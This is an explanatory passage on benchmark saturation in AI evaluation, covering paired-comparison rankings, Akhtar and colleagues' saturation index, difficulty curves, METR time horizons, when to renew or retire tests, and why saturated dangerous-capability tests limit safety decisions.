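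Slow testing probably delays progress as well. After changing an Atari agent, a developer can have it play hundreds of games overnight. Finding out whether a change to a robot policy improved it by ten points may take 300 supervised trials, and smaller improvements can go unnoticed.

### Can a ranking by paired comparison saturate?

A rating has no maximum, because a new policy can always beat the current leader. Atreya and colleagues add that evaluators can choose harder tasks as policies improve. But a comparison helps rank two policies only if their results differ. If two policies succeed 99% and 98% of the time, or 2% and 1% of the time, one succeeds and the other fails in about 3% of comparisons. A ranking can therefore saturate if evaluators keep setting easy tasks, and stagnate if the tasks are far too hard.

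RoboColosseum is closer to stagnation on its hardest tasks, where only one attempt in 250 succeeds. Progress scores help there because they can distinguish a robot that grasped a cup from one that missed it. When policies succeed at nearly every attempt, evaluators can still prefer the one that moves faster or more smoothly, so the ranking still separates policies but increasingly measures style instead of the ability to do the task.

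Telling closely rated systems apart also takes many comparisons. Arena, which ranks chatbots by paired comparison, describes a case where the same model was entered twice and rated 1069 and 1054. Arena notes that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. On this scale, a model with a true lead of 15 points wins about 52% of the time. Detecting that lead reliably would take about 4,200 direct comparisons between the two models, nearly the total for all eight systems in RoboColosseum. If each rating has a margin of error of about 24 points, a developer who enters ten equally good versions and publishes only the best rating can also gain more than 15 points by luck.

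The blog post on leaderboards suggests that RoboArena may be easy to saturate, since the order of its top models keeps changing and old ones remain competitive. A lack of progress would explain those signs just as well, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In RoboColosseum, the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2 had an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average opponent, depending on the type of task, but its actual success rates were between 6% and 13%.

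## What studies of many benchmarks say about saturation

In 2022, Ott and colleagues compared the score histories of hundreds of benchmarks and found that progress had soon levelled off in about a third of them. According to Akhtar and colleagues, 29 of 60 popular text benchmarks were highly saturated by 2026. That count depends heavily on their formula, which can rate an unsolved test as saturated.

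### Three shapes of progress

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that collected scores from research papers. It covered 3,765 benchmarks for image and language processing, but only about half of these had results from three or more dates. The team used a neural network to group score curves by shape, keeping only curves with at least five record scores over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks:

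| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The second group includes both saturated and stagnant benchmarks, because the team had no reliable ceiling for most benchmarks and measured progress against the best reported score. ARC-AGI-1 later followed the third pattern.

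### What went with saturation in 60 text benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks from the reports of major developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They kept those with regular use, clear scoring and enough recent results, and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, so that they could check which ones went with saturation:

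| Property | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Up to 24 months, over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated |
| Size | Smaller and larger test sets | Smaller sets more saturated |
| Access | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Answers | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Question style | 14 built from templates, 46 not | No clear difference |
| Language | 44 English, 16 multilingual | English more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
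| Authors | Experts, crowd workers | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages |

The difference between old and new benchmarks was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size had the most consistent effects when the researchers considered all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed benchmark. Another possible explanation is that older tests were easier, because their designers only had to challenge the weaker models of the time.

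The result for private test data is weak evidence because it rests on four benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the Wilson interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%, so hiding the data could help a lot or not at all.

Benchmarks written by experts can saturate too. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure, but later in 2026 the best system scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

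All 60 benchmarks use text, so applying these findings to games and robots is an inference. Keeping a benchmark's tasks fixed probably has the same effect in robotics, since developers have trained robot policies on LIBERO's unchanging tasks for years. The findings on answer format don't obviously apply to a test where a robot has to wash a pan.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues rate each benchmark with an index that compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. For a test with n tasks, they calculate

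SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is a standard error for the gap between the two scores, so R is the size of the gap relative to the noise. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 15 were in the high range and 14 in the very high.

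The usual standard error divides by n instead of √n. The researchers chose √n because their tests range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, and if they divided by n, the largest tests would almost never count as saturated.

Suppose that the scores of 98.7% and 96.9% on LIBERO, each from 2,000 trials, are the best and fifth-best. The square root of 2,000 is 44.7, so SE is

√((0.987 × 0.013 + 0.969 × 0.031) / 44.7) ≈ 0.031

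The gap is 0.018, so R is about 0.58 and the index is exp(−0.34), or 0.71, which puts LIBERO just inside the high range. With the full 2,000, SE falls to 0.0046, R rises to 3.9 and the index is practically zero.

The next table repeats the calculation for three other tests. Math-500 is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a general test that its makers regularly update. Only four models had launch scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the calculation uses the lowest of these in place of the fifth.

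| Test | Best score | Gap to fifth | Tasks or trials | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 99.2% | 1.0 point | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | about 79% | 1.1 points | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LIBERO | 98.7% | 1.8 points | 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| ARC-AGI-3 at launch | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 55 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

ARC-AGI-3 has a higher index than Math-500, although the best model had solved almost none of it. The ARC-AGI-3 figure is rough because its score is not a simple share of tasks solved, but the result follows from the index using the best score so far as the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe such cases as stagnation. The index should therefore always appear next to the best score, and "29 of 60" does not mean that models have mastered 29 tests.

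The choice between √n and n affects the count of saturated benchmarks even more. Switching to the full n left the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% kept the same rating on the five-step scale from very low to very high. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting the saturated ones.

The usual formula is not clearly better, because it accounts only for sampling error, while scores also vary with the software, the settings and the people who run the test. The policy π0 scored 1.8 points lower when another group repeated its LIBERO test, a drop as large as the gap in the example. The larger error estimate from using √n makes some allowance for this variation, although it has no theoretical basis for LIBERO in particular.

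The formula also partly explains why small tests appeared more saturated. If two tests have the same scores, it gives the one with more tasks a lower index. Larger tests do separate models better, but the study can't show how much of the pattern comes from that and how much from the formula.

Other researchers have begun to use the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it, with the same settings, to code, maths and question-answering tests and to seven writing benchmarks.

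### How long a test stays useful

The index describes a benchmark at one moment. To estimate how long a test will last, it helps to know how scores rise as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the slope. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

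The team fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several tests link those tests, so the method can compare two models that never took the same one. The units are arbitrary, so the team set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 12% and GPT-5 would score 90%. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

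A model scores 10% when a(C − D) is −2.197 and 90% when it is +2.197. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.39/a units of ability. If the best models gain v units a year, the test stays in this range for

4.39 / (a × v) years

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Progress may have sped up since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This figure is uncertain and covers only one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

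| Slope | Ability needed to go from 10% to 90% | Useful life at 0.55 units a year | Useful life at 1.1 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 units | 8 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 2.20 units | 4 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 1.10 units | 2 years | 1 year |
| 8 | 0.55 units | 1 year | 6 months |

A test lasts longer if it mixes easy and hard tasks, because different tasks become informative at different times. Suppose a test has three equal groups of tasks, each with a slope of 4, and difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. A model needs an ability of about 0.78 to score 10% overall and about 3.22 to score 90%. That range is 2.44 units, compared with 1.10 for one group alone. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the mixed test lasts about 4.4 years instead of 2.

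Mixing easy, middle and hard tasks makes a test last longer, but the test then needs more tasks to tell similar models apart. A model with an ability of 2 solves nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so only the middle group gives much information about it. Distinguishing it from a slightly better model takes about 2.6 times as many tasks as on a test made up entirely of the middle group.

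These estimates assume that one number can describe a model's ability, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The curve also doesn't account for lucky guesses.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme exception. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Even if models improved by 1.1 units a year, that rise would require a slope of more than 10. More likely, models improved much faster at this kind of game than in general, so the average pace was a poor guide to how long the test would last. The average pace is an even poorer guide for robot policies, because the data covers only language models.

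Difficulty estimates are especially unreliable for new tests, because when every model scores close to zero, the data fits a hard test and an extremely hard one about equally well. Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. They ranked the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests in late 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

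### Task lengths from software to driving

METR compares models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may take much more or less time. Unlike a percentage score, a scale in hours has no maximum, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driving software:

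| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | – | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind software and reasoning but improved at a similar rate, so a low score in one field does not by itself mean slow progress there. METR cautions that its figure for any single benchmark is noisy, partly because METR often had to guess how long the tasks would take people.

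For driving, METR used owners' reports of how far their cars travelled before a person had to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, and the average time between them is m, the chance of driving for a time t without one is exp(−t/m). This falls to 50% when t is m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. The slow growth may be specific to Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Owners may also use the software mainly on roads it handles well.

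METR took its robot data from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and used the length of each demonstration as the human time. The study's summary gives no time horizon for robots, but BEHAVIOR allows a rough estimate. The 2026 winner completed 48% of its attempts at chores that take a person about six minutes on average, so its time horizon would be roughly six minutes, though only for chores it had practised in simulation.

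Task length may also be the wrong measure for robots. Turning a key takes a person a few seconds but requires great precision. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on their versions of the "Robot Olympics" tasks, which include using a key. They consider the main obstacle to be new objects and places, not the length of the job. METR found that length also had little effect on the difficulty of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

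Even for software, difficulty does not rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

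METR's software tasks have since become too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says the interval is so wide because the task set is nearly saturated and contains few very long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

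METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examines abilities that could speed up AI research, not driving or robotics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks again leave room for scores to rise, but the scores now depend on human judgement, which is slower than an automatic check and may be less consistent.

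### Renewing, enlarging or retiring a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly, making them larger and deciding in advance when to retire them.

New tasks are the best protection against memorised answers, and harder ones can also leave more room for improvement. But new tasks of the same kind do not necessarily separate the best models. LiveBench is updated regularly, yet its index is 0.99. Its best score is only about 79%, so the updates may have preserved some room for improvement without helping to rank the best models. Changing the tasks also makes progress harder to track, because a score of 60% on the new version may reflect more ability than 80% on the old one. Ho and colleagues' method can connect the two versions if enough models take both.

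Adding tasks reduces noise slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many. It also helps less near the ceiling. In the Slay the Spire example, telling two systems apart took about 1,500 games per system at the easy setting and 75 at the hard one. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $340 per game, and at that price 1,500 games would cost $510,000 for one model. When scores are near the ceiling and runs are this expensive, harder tasks are a better investment than more tasks of the same difficulty.

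Correcting a benchmark's faulty tasks can take less work than adding new ones. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Adding similar problems would not have removed this artificial limit on scores.

Retiring a test makes sense when it can no longer rank the best systems and the remaining failures are mostly due to errors in the test itself. Ott and colleagues warn that researchers who keep using such a test may end up making improvements that only suit its quirks. Developers can still run a retired test to check that a new model has not lost an old ability, or to rank smaller and cheaper models. Researchers should also run the old test alongside its replacement for a while, so that they can put scores from both on one scale.

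### When a test can no longer rule out a danger

A saturated test is a bigger problem for safety decisions than for rankings. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. A developer could not have used METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the model was safe because it couldn't do a week's work unaided. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, but its upper estimate was 66 hours, more than a normal working week.

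OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, in September 2026. The company describes this score as the limit of what the test can measure. OpenAI could no longer cite ExploitBench as evidence that its model lacked a dangerous ability. The score does not prove that Astra could break into a well-defended network, but ruling that out would require a harder test. If Astra's successor also scores 100%, ExploitBench will not show whether the new model is more dangerous.
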